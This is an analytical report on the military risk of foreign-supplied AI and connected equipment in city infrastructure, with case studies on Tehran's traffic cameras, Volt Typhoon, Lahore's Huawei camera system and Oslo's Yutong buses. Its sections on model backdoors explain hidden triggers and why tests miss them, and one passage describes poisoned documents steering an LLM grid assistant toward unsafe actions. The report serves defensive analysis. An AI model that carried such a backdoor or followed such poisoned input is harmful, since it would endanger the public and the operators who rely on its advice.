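# Foreign-built AI in critical infrastructure as a hidden military vulnerability

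## What the risk is and how a supplier could act on it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly endanger public safety or the economy, such as power, water, transport, communications and hospitals. The cities and utilities that run these systems increasingly buy artificial intelligence (AI), and equipment that AI helps to run, from companies in other countries. The seller usually stays involved after delivery and may store the data, diagnose faults remotely and send new software for as long as the product is in use. Supplier access is the general name for any technical means by which a supplier can read from, change or stop a system after delivery.

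Customers know about most supplier access and pay for it. The military worry is what a supplier, or a government with power over it, could do with that access in a crisis. A second worry is that the product contains a backdoor, meaning a deliberately hidden way into a system or a hidden behaviour its maker can trigger. An update channel described in the contract is supplier access but not a backdoor, though the difference might matter little to the customer in a war.

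### Where AI sits in a city

Road traffic is the most visible use. Police in Shanghai run an AI model at 360 intersections and credit it with a 12.9 percent rise in average speeds, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). Camera analytics, a related use, picks out vehicles, number plates or faces in video. Electricity and water companies use demand forecasts from models to decide how much power to schedule or water to pump.

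Some operators may add assistants that run on large language models. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, examines the case of a grid operator whose assistant reads manuals and incident tickets and recommends switching actions. An attacker who corrupted one of those documents, or an update to the model, could get the assistant to recommend a plausible but unsafe action, and a tired operator might accept it.

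Vehicles carry AI too, and many send data back to their makers. AI also reaches infrastructure less visibly, through programmers who use it to write code, and the finished program may contain no AI.

Suppose a city buys a traffic system from abroad. Its sensors, which are cameras and road detectors, measure how many vehicles wait at each junction. A network carries the measurements to a cloud service, which runs on computers in a data centre, often operated by the supplier. The service stores past measurements and gives the city's engineers a screen to work from. A model turns the measurements into signal timings, and the control equipment, a computer in a roadside cabinet, switches the lamps. This computer is an example of operational technology, the engineers' term for computers that sense and control physical equipment such as pumps, signals and switchgear.

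Real products divide the work differently. In Beijing's Haidian district, a model analyses traffic flow and queues and produces about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds, and the system lengthens the green at a crowded junction by 1 to 15 seconds, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). Cities Today's *Tucson cuts congestion by 46 percent with AI* describes a system in Tucson, Arizona, that processes its data locally and uses a cloud connection for predictions. The Canadian firm Miovision relies more on the cloud. *Miovision launches AI traffic signal platform* (Payne, 2026) describes an assistant that generates new timing plans and an interface that staff use to adjust signals remotely. A city can see less of the work when more of it happens in a supplier's data centre.

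The layers also differ in how much harm they allow. Signal cabinets usually contain a separate safety device that sets the lights flashing if two conflicting directions get green at once, and some designs let the model change only how long a green lasts, with pedestrian times fixed. A supplier that tampered with the model could therefore jam a city's traffic more easily than it could cause collisions. Links between systems add to the danger. *Cybersecurity Best Practices for Smart Cities* (2023) warns that an intruder in a city's sensor network might get into its emergency alerts. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued the guide with other American agencies and partners in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

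### Foreign to whom

Whether a supplier is foreign depends on the buyer, so American systems are foreign in Paris and Beijing just as Chinese systems are in Oslo. Both countries export widely. *China's Smart Cities Development* (Atha, Callahan and colleagues, 2020) counted 398 reported exports of smart-city technology by 34 Chinese firms to 106 countries, and found no clear information on what data the firms and the local governments had agreed to share. Google's Green Light, which uses AI and Google Maps data to recommend traffic-signal timings, was live in 18 cities on four continents by May 2025, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). Vancouver joined in July 2026 at no charge, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026). Google has fairly little control over the signals there,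 since Green Light only recommends changes and city engineers make them.

Governments worry less about a supplier's nationality than about who can put pressure on it. Non-technical risk is risk from a supplier's ownership, home-country law or government ties, rather than from flaws in its product. A high-risk supplier is one a government restricts because of who can influence it, whether or not anyone has found a flaw. The NIS Cooperation Group's *EU ICT Supply Chain Security Toolbox* (2026), non-binding guidance from EU governments, uses "high-risk supplier" more broadly, also taking into account poor security practice and unwillingness to accept audits. It does not single out any country.

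*Warning* (2025), from the Czech cybersecurity agency NÚKIB, gives a high threat rating to sending system and user data to China and to letting anyone administer equipment from there. One reason it gives is a 2017 law that obliges every Chinese citizen and organisation to support national intelligence work. The law is good evidence that Beijing could demand a supplier's help, but it doesn't show that Beijing has done so in any particular case.

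A buyer may not know whose technology it has. A local firm can build its traffic product on an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters can be downloaded and run on the user's own machines, and the contract will name only the local firm. Two kinds of record would help. Model lineage traces the earlier models and data behind a model, and a bill of materials lists a product's components, which here would include its AI models and their origin. Thapa and colleagues judge that the tools for drawing up such lists for AI are still immature.

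### Five routes to an advantage

Copying data is the easiest option for the supplier, which only needs to read the data at one point, whether in the camera's software, through a support account, or in the cloud service. The city might notice cameras sending data to unfamiliar addresses or in unexpected volumes. But if the contract already places the archive in the supplier's data centre, a second copy made there leaves no trace on the city's network. Traffic data is valuable because it can be used to track vehicles. In Haidian, the cameras that supply data to the traffic signals also let police follow a vehicle from camera to camera until they get a clear view of its plate. *The Hidden National Security Risk in Smart Cities*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that an adversary could use archives of this kind to reconstruct the routines of soldiers and intelligence officers, or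 to identify a safe house long after the visits to it.

A supplier can use the maintenance and update channel to change equipment as well as read data from it. An over-the-air update is new software sent to equipment remotely, without a technician on site. To abuse the channel, the supplier must control the update server and the cryptographic key used to verify that software is genuine, and it normally controls both. The city might see a new version number, a restart or a log entry, but it usually cannot see what changed because the update arrives as machine code rather than source code. Even a thorough test at purchase therefore covers only the software installed at the time. Refusing updates is a poor solution because they also fix security holes. A city can test each update at a few junctions before installing it everywhere, though this leaves known holes open a little longer.

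Planting hidden behaviour in a model requires control over its training or over the file of parameters that training produces, but no connection to the model afterwards. The maker chooses a trigger, the input or circumstance that sets off the hidden behaviour. Researchers have trained such backdoors into models in experiments. In the traffic system, the trigger could be a date, or a pattern painted on the roof of a lorry and picked up by the city's own cameras. Until then the city would notice nothing. Afterwards it would see bad timing plans, which a model without a backdoor can also produce. ITU's *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*, a summary from the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists the response to exceptional conditions among the remaining limits of a system in Beijing's Tongzhou district. Running an open-weight model on isolated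 machines largely protects a city against the other ways a supplier could act through the model, but not against a backdoor.

A supplier can also leave weaknesses for others to exploit, either by fixing a known flaw slowly or by telling its own government about it before its customers. NÚKIB points to 2021 Chinese rules that require manufacturers to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of discovering it and forbid them to disclose it to foreigners. The ministry then informs the Ministry of State Security. If the city found anything, it would be an ordinary software flaw and perhaps an intruder with no visible tie to the supplier.

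Withdrawing service is the only route that a customer is likely to notice quickly. The supplier must control something the city continually needs, such as a cloud account, a licence, spare parts or security updates. The NIS Cooperation Group describes a scenario in which a supplier has served a country reliably for years. Relations between that country and the supplier's home country then sour, new laws in the home country override the supplier's contracts, and the supplier stops providing security updates and then goods.

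The harm depends on what the city can fall back on. Signals can return to fixed timings, which slows traffic but leaves the city in control. Changing supplier takes longer and costs more than that. For an AI signal pilot in Maricopa County, Arizona, the vendor's price was $115,810 per intersection to install and $10,050 a year to run, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Capital Cost of an AI-Driven Adaptive Signal Control* (2026). At that rate, installing the system at the 170 intersections to which the project extrapolated its results would cost about $19.7 million.

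### Why a model is harder to inspect than ordinary software

Programmers write ordinary software as instructions that other programmers can read. If the traffic program contained a rule to hold every light at red on a certain date, a reviewer with the source code could in principle find it. A model instead relies on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs look right. A hidden rule would be scattered among them in a form that a reviewer cannot simply read. Even a buyer who has all the parameters of an open-weight model understands little of how it works.

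The buyer must therefore rely heavily on tests, which give the advantage to whoever chose the trigger. If the trigger appears by chance in a fraction *p* of ordinary inputs, the probability that *n* random tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in a million, there is about a 90 percent chance that 100,000 tests will all miss the trigger, and a maker can push that chance very close to 100 percent by picking a rarer pattern. Thapa and colleagues warn that a backdoored model may pass standard validation if the test data lack the trigger.

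Ordinary software is also hard to inspect. Suppliers often withhold the source code, and NÚKIB argues that most states, including its own, lack the capacity to verify complex products regularly and effectively, especially when the manufacturer manages them remotely. The agency concludes that buyers must weigh trust in the supplier alongside technical tests. This conclusion seems hard to avoid, but it lets a government exclude a product without showing that anything is wrong with it.

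### Why a military would leave access unused

Pre-positioning means gaining access to a rival's infrastructure in peacetime for use in a later conflict. American agencies and foreign partners said in a February 2024 advisory, cited by the GAO (the audit office of the US Congress), that hackers sponsored by China were trying to do this in the Volt Typhoon campaign. A supplier with a maintenance channel would already have access and would not need to break in as those hackers did.

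This kind of access is most useful when a military operation depends on the infrastructure. Traffic jams around a port are usually just a nuisance, but they could delay a deployment if an army is moving equipment through the port that week. Using the access also tends to end it, because engineers investigate outages, and a discovery in one city would alert the supplier's other customers. A planner therefore has reason to wait, perhaps for most of the equipment's working life.

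Years of faultless service are therefore weak evidence against hidden access, but they are not evidence for it, since an honest supplier's record would look the same. Suppliers also have strong reasons to be honest, because a company that customers caught in sabotage could lose its export business. Hidden access becomes less dependable as customers replace equipment and change passwords, which weakens the argument for waiting to use it.

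### Accident, poor security and intent

When something goes wrong, the cause may be hard to establish. Suppose every signal in the city goes dark after an update. The supplier may have shipped a coding error, an intruder may have broken into its update server, or someone may have ordered the shutdown. All three would look the same from the street. The NIS Cooperation Group therefore defines a supply-chain incident by its effect, which is that something expected fails to arrive or something unwanted arrives. Malice, system failure and human error can each cause either result. In one of the group's scenarios, human error leads to a faulty antivirus update that takes down systems across Europe, and the guidance notes that users can rewrite such scenarios with a malicious cause.

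Weak passwords and unpatched software raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because a supplier that wanted a deniable way in would have reason to make it look like a mistake. The supplier usually holds the evidence that could show whether a flaw was deliberate, such as internal messages and development records.

Evidence about a supplier's access falls into three levels of strength. Possible access means that the design would permit access. Demonstrated access means that a test or record shows that the access exists. Demonstrated misuse means that a record shows that the access was used to harm the customer. In the traffic system, a manual that mentions remote updates would establish possible access. An engineer who watched the supplier's server load new software into a roadside cabinet would have demonstrated access. A log showing that the supplier's account shut down the signals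 during a dispute, for example, would demonstrate misuse. If an outsider had stolen that account, the log would still show misuse, but whether the supplier was involved would have to be established separately.

This report applies the same test to every case that follows, including those on buses and solar inverters, which involve little or no AI but provide some of the best evidence on supplier access. The scale measures how much has been proved, not how dangerous the access is. A supplier could copy archives inside its own data centre for years while outsiders could show only that access was possible. A government may still have good reason to act on possible access alone if a failure would be severe enough, as long as it does not claim that a design permitting access proves someone has used it.

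## City cameras in Tehran and Lahore

An Israeli air strike killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, at his compound in Tehran on 28 February 2026, at the start of a joint American and Israeli attack on Iran. Israeli officials say that the city's traffic cameras helped to find him. They describe hacking and mention no role for any camera supplier, but their account suggests how useful a city's sensors can be to an enemy in wartime. In Lahore, Pakistan, a subcontractor accused Huawei, the Chinese company that built the city's police camera system, of using a duplicate database in China to access Pakistani data.

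### Tehran's traffic cameras

The Financial Times published the fullest account, which also ran in The Irish Times as *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Israel had for years had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras, and that the encrypted images went to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel. One of them said that one camera was particularly useful because its angle showed where senior officials' bodyguards and drivers liked to park their own cars.

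An analyst can start with a car in a known parking place. Algorithms added details to a file on each guard: his address, his hours, his route to work and the official he usually protected. Intelligence officers call this a "pattern of life". The guards' movements reveal those of the officials they protect. If several guards turn up at an odd hour, an official is probably on his way.

Any AI used in the operation was on the Israeli side, and the account doesn't require the cameras to have had any. According to Berman (2026), in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*, an official said that Israel had sorted the data with its own AI tools. Omer Benjakob, a cybersecurity reporter at Haaretz, was more careful in NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026), saying that Israel had used, "or very likely used", techniques that a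 layperson would call AI. The Financial Times names one method, social network analysis, which looks for important people by their connections to others. Israel ran it on billions of data points, far more than analysts could have reviewed by hand.

The cameras were only one of hundreds of streams of intelligence. On the morning of the strike, they and hacked mobile phone networks were used to check that the meeting was going ahead and that senior officials were on their way. The Americans had firmer intelligence from a human source. Berman cites a New York Times report that the two countries had planned to open the war on the Friday night, but waited until Saturday morning because the CIA had learned where Khamenei would be. American intelligence therefore seems to have determined the timing, with the cameras helping to confirm it. However, an unnamed senior Israeli defence official told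 NPR that the cameras had enabled Israel's aircraft to locate Khamenei. Khamenei was also outside his two bunkers, which Israeli bombs could not reach.

All of this comes from people who spoke anonymously, had just carried out a successful operation, and had reasons to advertise their reach or to draw attention away from a better source of intelligence. NPR did not independently confirm the Financial Times's account of how Israel combined the footage with other data. None of the three reports cites a technical examination of a hacked camera, names the cameras' maker or explains how the hackers got in.

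Streaming video continuously from "nearly all" of Tehran's cameras would create a great deal of outgoing traffic, and encryption would hide its content but not its volume. Perhaps the hackers could reach nearly every camera but drew on only a few at a time, or perhaps nobody in Tehran was monitoring the network. On the scale of evidence set out earlier, the case falls a little short of demonstrated misuse, which requires a record. But officials of the attacking side were describing their own operation, so their account is stronger evidence than an accusation from a rival would be.

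The Tehran case provides almost no evidence about suppliers. Hackers sometimes get in by stealing a supplier's maintenance account. The report of this hack does not explain the method, so it cannot rule that out, but nobody has offered evidence that it happened here. Iran had built the network at least partly to watch its own people, and Berman describes it as part of a state surveillance apparatus believed to help the authorities identify and pursue protesters. Anyone with access to a network that can follow a protester across the city can also use it to follow a bodyguard.

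Iran had already hacked closed-circuit cameras in Jerusalem during the war of June 2025, The Irish Times reports, to see in real time the damage that Israeli censors were keeping off the air. On the night before the 2026 attack, NPR's official said, Israeli generals made sure that their cars were not in their usual places at military headquarters in Tel Aviv, in case Iranian spotters were looking for signs of war.

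Unlike sabotage, copying footage need not reveal that an intruder has access, and in Tehran it apparently went on for years. But the footage lost its value once the war began. Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, points out that bombs disrupt the routines that a pattern of life records, and likely targets go underground. About four hours into the attack, the Iranian government cut off the internet nationwide, and Uren suggests that successful hacking may push a victim towards such measures. An enemy who wants to use a city's cameras for targeting therefore has to get into them long before the war.

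### Volt Typhoon

The Chinese-sponsored hackers of the Volt Typhoon campaign may want to shut infrastructure down, whereas Israel wanted to use it for surveillance. American agencies confirmed in February 2024 that the group had compromised communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater organisations in the United States and its territories, according to TSA (2024), the American transport security agency. Their accompanying advisory, CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, reported signs that the hackers had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

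They usually got in through flaws in internet-facing equipment, such as routers and firewalls. After that they were hard to detect because they kept their access by using functions already built into the system rather than malware, according to the agencies' guidance for executives, carried by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. An intruder who uses an administrator's password and tools looks much like an administrator, and a virus scanner has nothing to find. A login at the wrong hour or from the wrong machine may reveal the intruder, so the advisory recommends that operators turn on logging and store the logs centrally.

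The agencies confirmed that the group had gained access, though by hacking and not as a supplier. Its purpose is inferred. The summary of the advisory states only that the group "may be positioning" itself to support disruptive attacks, and the agencies did not report that it had used these footholds to cut off anyone's power or water. CISA and its partners listed four urgent actions for operators: patching internet-facing systems, adopting phishing-resistant login checks, logging activity, and planning for when a manufacturer stops supporting a product. None of these concerns a supplier's nationality. Equipment gets no more security fixes once support ends, and coming from a friendly country does not make it safer.

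### Lahore Safe City

Huawei is a leading seller of "safe city" systems, which connect street cameras to police software, often with facial recognition. It says it has built them in hundreds of cities. According to the news site ProPakistani, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that no country had signed more agreements for them than Pakistan. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, has also exported a city platform. In 2018 it announced it would bring City Brain, its traffic-management system, to Kuala Lumpur.

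Pakistan's first safe city was Islamabad, where Huawei and the national database authority finished a $125 million system in 2016, according to Digital Rights Monitor. Lahore's command centre followed in January 2018. The Punjab Safe Cities Authority runs the system, which includes cameras that recognise faces and number plates, traffic control and police alerts. Huawei won the Lahore contract with a $150 million bid, ahead of Motorola Solutions and Nokia. *The Lahore Safe City project*, by the British engineering firm Arup, describes the firm's teams as technical advisers to the authority who gave confidence that suppliers had specified, tested and commissioned the system to international standards.

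The project led to two allegations, one about radio hardware and one about a database, and neither concerns the project's AI.

The hardware was a set of wireless network cards that Huawei had placed behind other equipment in the 1,800 cabinets it installed for the cameras. The authority's staff discovered the cards and in 2017 asked Huawei to remove them, which it did. Daily Pakistan's *Huawei WiFi modules removed from Safe City s surveillance system*, which draws on a BBC report, gives both sides. The authority said that Huawei had mentioned the cards in its bidding documents and had explained that they would let engineers find faults without opening a cabinet. A source on the project thought the mention was unclear. Two people involved in the project said that Huawei had never supplied an app to use the wireless link, and that engineers could already manage the cabinets remotely over the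 main network. A Huawei spokesman said there had been a "misunderstanding" and that the cards were there to provide diagnostic information.

Nobody disputes that the cards were there, but whether they gave anyone access is unknown because, according to a source, there was no chance to test them before Huawei removed them. The evidence therefore supports only possible access. The fault-finding explanation is plausible, since a technician in the street can work faster without unlocking a cabinet, but it would be more convincing if Huawei had also supplied the software the technician would need. The cards look like a rather poor covert channel for a supplier, because someone would have to stand near a cabinet to use one, and a supplier with remote management over the main network would hardly need to. They would have been more useful to an outsider. The authority removed the risk by asking for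 the cards to be taken out, but it also lost most of the evidence. It would have learned more by leaving a few cabinets as they were and having a laboratory examine them.

The second allegation reached an American court in August 2021, when Business Efficiency Solutions (BES), a small contractor from Buena Park, California, sued Huawei for theft of trade secrets. BES had worked for Huawei on the Lahore project, and it also claimed that Huawei had made it build a back door. The case is No. 8:21-cv-01330 in the federal court for the Central District of California, according to Daily Times.

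BES had written software called the Data Exchange System, which combined national identity card, foreigner registration, tax and criminal records for the police. According to the complaint, Huawei demanded in 2017 that BES install a duplicate in Suzhou, China, which would give Huawei direct access to the data coming in from Lahore. BES first asked Huawei to get permission from the Lahore command centre, PPIC3. "Please get an approval from PPIC3, in writing", Mr Nawaz of BES wrote in an email attached to the lawsuit. BES says Huawei replied that a test needed no approval, and threatened to withhold payment and end its contracts. Huawei later said it had the approval, and BES installed the duplicate. Mr Nawaz told an interviewer that Huawei had refused to show any evidence of the approval.

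Dawn's *Huawei denies allegations of spying in Pakistan* (2021) reports the company's response. Huawei said there was no evidence that it had ever put a back door in any product. It acknowledged a separate version of the Lahore system in China, but said this was a test version, physically isolated from the customer's live network, and that no live data could have been extracted from it. It also pointed to its history with BES. Huawei had begun arbitration against BES in Islamabad in September 2018, nearly three years before the American suit, and BES had since stopped operating and had no revenue. A bankrupt partner with unpaid bills has a motive to state its case as strongly as it can, but that doesn't make its emails less authentic.

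Huawei admitted that the duplicate existed, but the parties disagree about whether it was connected to Lahore. Adrian Nish, then head of threat intelligence at a unit of the British defence company BAE Systems, said that suppliers quite often build a duplicate for testing, but that the two systems "should not talk to each other". A test database needs records, which can be invented or real. Real records could be copied across once on a disk, even if the duplicate was physically isolated from the live network. Huawei's statement, as Dawn reports it, does not specify which kind the Suzhou system held.

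The customer's findings favour Huawei, within limits. Kamran Khan, the authority's chief operating officer, said in August 2021 that its own teams had so far found no evidence of a breach, though they were still looking, and that a third-party audit had found none either. In the reported remarks, he did not name the auditor or describe its method. Auditors in Lahore could look for unexplained connections to China if the old logs survived, but they could not see what was on a computer in Suzhou. The authority also had a stake in the result, since a breach of identity and tax records would have been its failure as much as Huawei's.

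Khan also defended the project by telling Dawn that Huawei had access only to the cameras installed in the city and held no other data, a remark that most of the coverage passed over. He meant to reassure, but his remark is a named official's statement that the supplier could reach the cameras of a city of millions. This is the closest the affair comes to demonstrated supplier access, and that access was not hidden. The back-door claim shows at most that access was possible. The public record contains no demonstrated misuse. BES alleged that Huawei had extracted data, but the press reports of the case contain no log, leaked file or court finding.

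They also don't say how the suit ended. It was apparently still active in September 2022, when ProPakistani (2022) mentioned it in a report on the state of the cameras. By then 2,500 of Lahore's 7,678 cameras were out of order, and almost 1,000 of the facial recognition cameras were malfunctioning. Such failures are much more ordinary than espionage, but they were probably a more immediate problem for the police. Late payments may have been part of the cause. Lok Sujag's *A blurred image* quotes a man as saying that "Huawei often stops working due to the delays in the payment". If he is right, the supplier had already shown that it could withdraw service, for ordinary commercial reasons.

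Punjab kept working with Huawei despite all this. In December 2024 the province announced that it would work with the company to make Lahore Pakistan's first smart city, according to Arab News. By June 2026 the camera network had grown well beyond Lahore, with 17,000 cameras and feeds from 43 cities going to the authority's headquarters, according to CW Pakistan's *Punjab Safe Cities Completes 17000 Camera Network Across All Districts* (2026). Even if Huawei is trustworthy, collecting so many feeds in one building makes it an attractive target for hackers, and the Tehran case suggests how a capable enemy might use them.

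### British advice to councils

British officials have worried mainly about suppliers. ITPro's *NCSC warns councils over ‘foreign influence’ in smart city projects* describes growing anxiety that local councils might sign agreements that give foreign state-backed companies unchecked influence over critical infrastructure. By then the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which also oversaw Britain's inspection of Huawei's telecoms code, had published guidance for councils. Its *Connected Places* (2021), titled after the government's term for smart cities, sets out principles for designing, building and running them. It warns that an attack could disrupt critical functions and in some cases endanger residents, and that damage to a council's reputation could make citizens less willing to take part. The science and technology ministry (DSIT) has since compiled this and other advice for buyers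 and operators in its *Secure connected places (smart cities) guidance collection*.

NCSC's *Connected Places Cyber Security Principles infographic* (2024) lists what a council should understand about its suppliers, including their approach to foreign influence and more routine matters such as minimum security requirements, staff vetting and the reporting of suspicious activity. A buyer in Lahore's position could have used most of this list. If the contract had required Huawei to declare every radio in a cabinet, and to say where any test copy would be kept and whose records it would hold, there would have been much less to argue about afterwards. A supplier acting in bad faith could have lied, but a false written answer is a breach of contract, which is much easier to prove than espionage.

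The question about foreign influence would have been little help to a city in Tehran's position, because Israel did not need to be its supplier. There is also no sign that Iran had sold Jerusalem its cameras, or that Volt Typhoon's sponsors had sold American utilities the equipment that the hackers came in through. A council that replaces a Chinese system with a British one cuts off the Chinese supplier's maintenance channel, which may well be worth doing, but an enemy can still get in through an unpatched router or a stolen password and see the same pictures. Patching and strong passwords also do not stop a supplier whose login is genuine.

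Changing suppliers also carries risks, and the NCSC list includes how to move safely to a new one. Two companies will probably need access to the same network for some months, and someone has to copy years of footage from one archive to the other. The old supplier's accounts keep working after it leaves until the council closes them.

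## Remote access to Chinese-made buses in Oslo

In the summer of 2025, Oslo's public transport authority, Ruter, took two electric buses into a disused mine to test what their makers could do to them remotely. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. The buses have human drivers, and the case involves little or no AI. But Ruter tested the product itself, whereas outsiders in the Lahore dispute could only compare the two sides' statements.

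Norway's transport minister, Jon-Ivar Nygård, counts buses among the things the country needs for civilian and military purposes in crises and war, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). An adviser at the Norwegian National Security Authority says in Viseth's *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa* (2026) that if the authorities plan to evacuate people by bus, the buses have to be running when the evacuation happens. Of Ruter's 1,401 buses, 305 come from China, and Oslo has ordered 76 more, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*.

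### Two buses inside a mountain

Rock blocks mobile signals, so testers inside a mountain can watch what a bus tries to send without interference from its maker or anyone else outside. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes one scenario in which the buses' cameras send pictures out and another in which the supplier uses its digital access to affect the bus.

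The cameras were not connected to the internet, so Ruter saw no risk of their transmitting images. Anyone who wanted to use the buses to watch Oslo, as Israel reportedly used traffic cameras to watch Tehran, would need another way to access the cameras. Other data did leave the bus, and Viseth reports that data meant for storage in Germany also ended up in China, though she does not specify what it was.

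The two buses differed on the second scenario. The VDL could not receive over-the-air updates, so Ruter found it "not that interesting". Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics, and the connection reached the control system for the battery and power supply. It ran over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card, which is not suspicious in itself, since a SIM card from one European country normally works in the others. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it inoperable.

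Some of the press dropped the qualification. Nordisk Bil, drawing on the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, wrote that the maker could remotely stop the bus and power it off. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* points out that Ruter reported no shutdown. The test therefore showed that the supplier could access the power system, and its ability to stop the bus is inferred from that access. That inference is fairly safe, because a company that can replace the software controlling the power supply can probably write a version that cuts the power. Nobody has produced evidence that Yutong ever did so.

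The experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese software-update platform that Yutong and other companies use. They reported the weaknesses to the platform's owner, which has since dealt with them. This finding got less attention than the SIM card but may matter as much, because an intruder who took over the update servers might reach the buses without any help from Yutong or the Chinese government.

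### One way in and out

Ruter's experts were fairly optimistic because the Yutong bus is fairly simple. Its systems are largely separate, and only one connection links its critical functions to the outside world. An operator that controls this connection can control everything the maker sends to those functions. In a vehicle with several connections, the operator would have to find and guard them all, and might miss one.

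Ruter is developing firewalls to keep control of the buses local. It is also introducing a delay so that it can inspect updates from Yutong's server before they reach the buses.

Ruter's staff could probably see when an update came, how large it was and whether it was addressed to one bus or to all of them. They would find it much harder to tell what the software would do once installed, especially if Yutong encrypts it. The delay is most useful against an order to stop the whole fleet on the first day of a crisis, because Ruter would only have to block incoming messages. It would not stop a hidden instruction, already installed by an earlier update, to shut down on a certain date.

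Removing the SIM card would be simpler. Norwegian investigators concluded that this would block remote deactivation but would also disable other connected services, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*. Nordisk Bil gives the example of passengers losing live information about whether a bus is on time. The maker could no longer diagnose faults remotely, and a technician would have to visit each bus to update it. Nordisk Bil says the Norwegians did remove the cards, but Ruter mentions only the firewalls and the delay, neither of which would make much sense on a bus with no connection.

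### Yutong's denial

Yutong called Ruter's findings "technically impossible", according to *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The company said that its update system has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking. It said that over-the-air updates need the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, the interface and diagnostics. It also said that it keeps its European data encrypted on Amazon servers in Frankfurt and uses the data only for maintenance and improvement.

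Part of Yutong's account is compatible with Ruter's test. Ruter never claimed that Yutong could steer or brake a bus, and Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025), an Associated Press report, says that nobody can drive the buses remotely. Ruter was concerned about the battery and power supply, because a bus cannot run if its power system is shut down, even if its steering is isolated. The two accounts do conflict over whether updates can reach that system, and Ruter's has the advantage of being based on an examination of a bus. Yutong could settle the matter by letting an independent laboratory try to switch off a bus through the update channel.

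The operator's approval is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Yutong could presumably remove the approval step if it is part of the company's own software, but could not bypass it from abroad if the operator has to do something physical, such as plugging in a cable.

### How far two vehicles can take the argument

Testing one bus can prove that a kind of access exists, but not that every bus in a fleet has it. Yutong sold 17,149 buses abroad in 2025, according to EconoTimes. A manufacturer can fit different equipment for different countries or change the software from one month to the next. The test also did not cover Ruter's buses from BYD, another large Chinese manufacturer. The reassuring result about the cameras has the same limits, and a later model might well connect its cameras to the internet.

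The comparison with the Dutch bus supports only limited conclusions, because the two vehicles differed in age as well as country of origin. Makers have been adding remote updates to newer models, and Sustainable Bus notes that the new Mercedes eIntouro has them. A new European bus would have been a better comparison, and it might have had the same kind of channel as the Yutong.

A test of this kind also cannot reveal intent. A channel built for repairs could be physically identical to one built for sabotage, and Yutong has an ordinary commercial reason to want a repair channel. The case for worrying about Yutong in particular is not technical. RSIS describes the company as partly owned by the Chinese government, and China's 2017 intelligence law covers it.

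Movia, the transport company for Copenhagen and eastern Denmark, runs 469 Chinese-made electric buses, 262 of them from Yutong. It told the Associated Press that Norwegian advisers had presented the findings as a problem for all vehicles with "these kind of electronics built in", rather than a Chinese one. The Guardian, as Sustainable Bus relays it, quoted Movia's chief operating officer as blaming "Chinese electronics". The two wordings lead to different policies. If the problem is connected electronics in general, changing the supplier's nationality changes only which government could exploit them, whereas if it is Chinese electronics, European buses with Chinese parts have it too.

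### The Danish and British inquiries

On 16 September 2026, Movia released an assessment by the accountancy firm EY based on questionnaires and documents. Movia had neither commissioned nor planned a test like Ruter's, which involved driving into a mine. EconoTimes reports that the assessment gave Movia no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others. Yutong's documents fully met EY's criteria in the software-update category.

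A perfect score on paper does little to answer the question Ruter had raised, because EY did not technically test the buses and gave no audit assurance. The assessment was better suited to finding gaps in contracts, and Movia says it will now seek clearer terms on remote access, updates and the reporting of security incidents. Later that month, Hemmer-Hansen (2026) reported in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* that Movia would tighten its security in response to the Norwegian trial.

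Danish officials have no record of misuse. According to a note from Copenhagen's city government, the Danish Agency for Civil Protection rates the general threat of cyber-espionage against transport as very high, but knows of no concrete threat of surveillance or spying from Chinese electric buses. Movia estimated in August 2025 that choosing European-made buses in future tenders would cost an extra 13 million to 26 million kroner a year.

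The British inquiry reached much the same conclusion. RSIS says it closed on 3 January 2026, but that cannot be when the result was published, because on 26 March a transport minister was still refusing to disclose anything before Parliament's Transport Committee had heard it (Lightwood, 2026, in *Buses*). The committee received the result on 22 May in a letter from the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises. England has just over 600 Yutong buses, about 2 percent of all its buses but roughly an eighth of its electric ones. Alexander judged that the risk was under control, based on discussions with the industry and on the Vehicle Certification Agency's finding that Yutong's update procedures met the government's expectations.

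Those procedures require a technician to install updates in a workshop. Yutong's British dealer, Pelican, introduced the rule earlier in 2025 and says that over-the-air updates are not available on buses sold in the UK, according to Route One's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025). The operator must also give written permission. This makes it harder for anyone in China to stop many buses at once, but only if Yutong has no other connection to the buses' power system, which the rule does not establish. Software that a technician loads from a laptop also still comes from Yutong, so it could contain a hidden instruction, though it would take longer to reach many buses.

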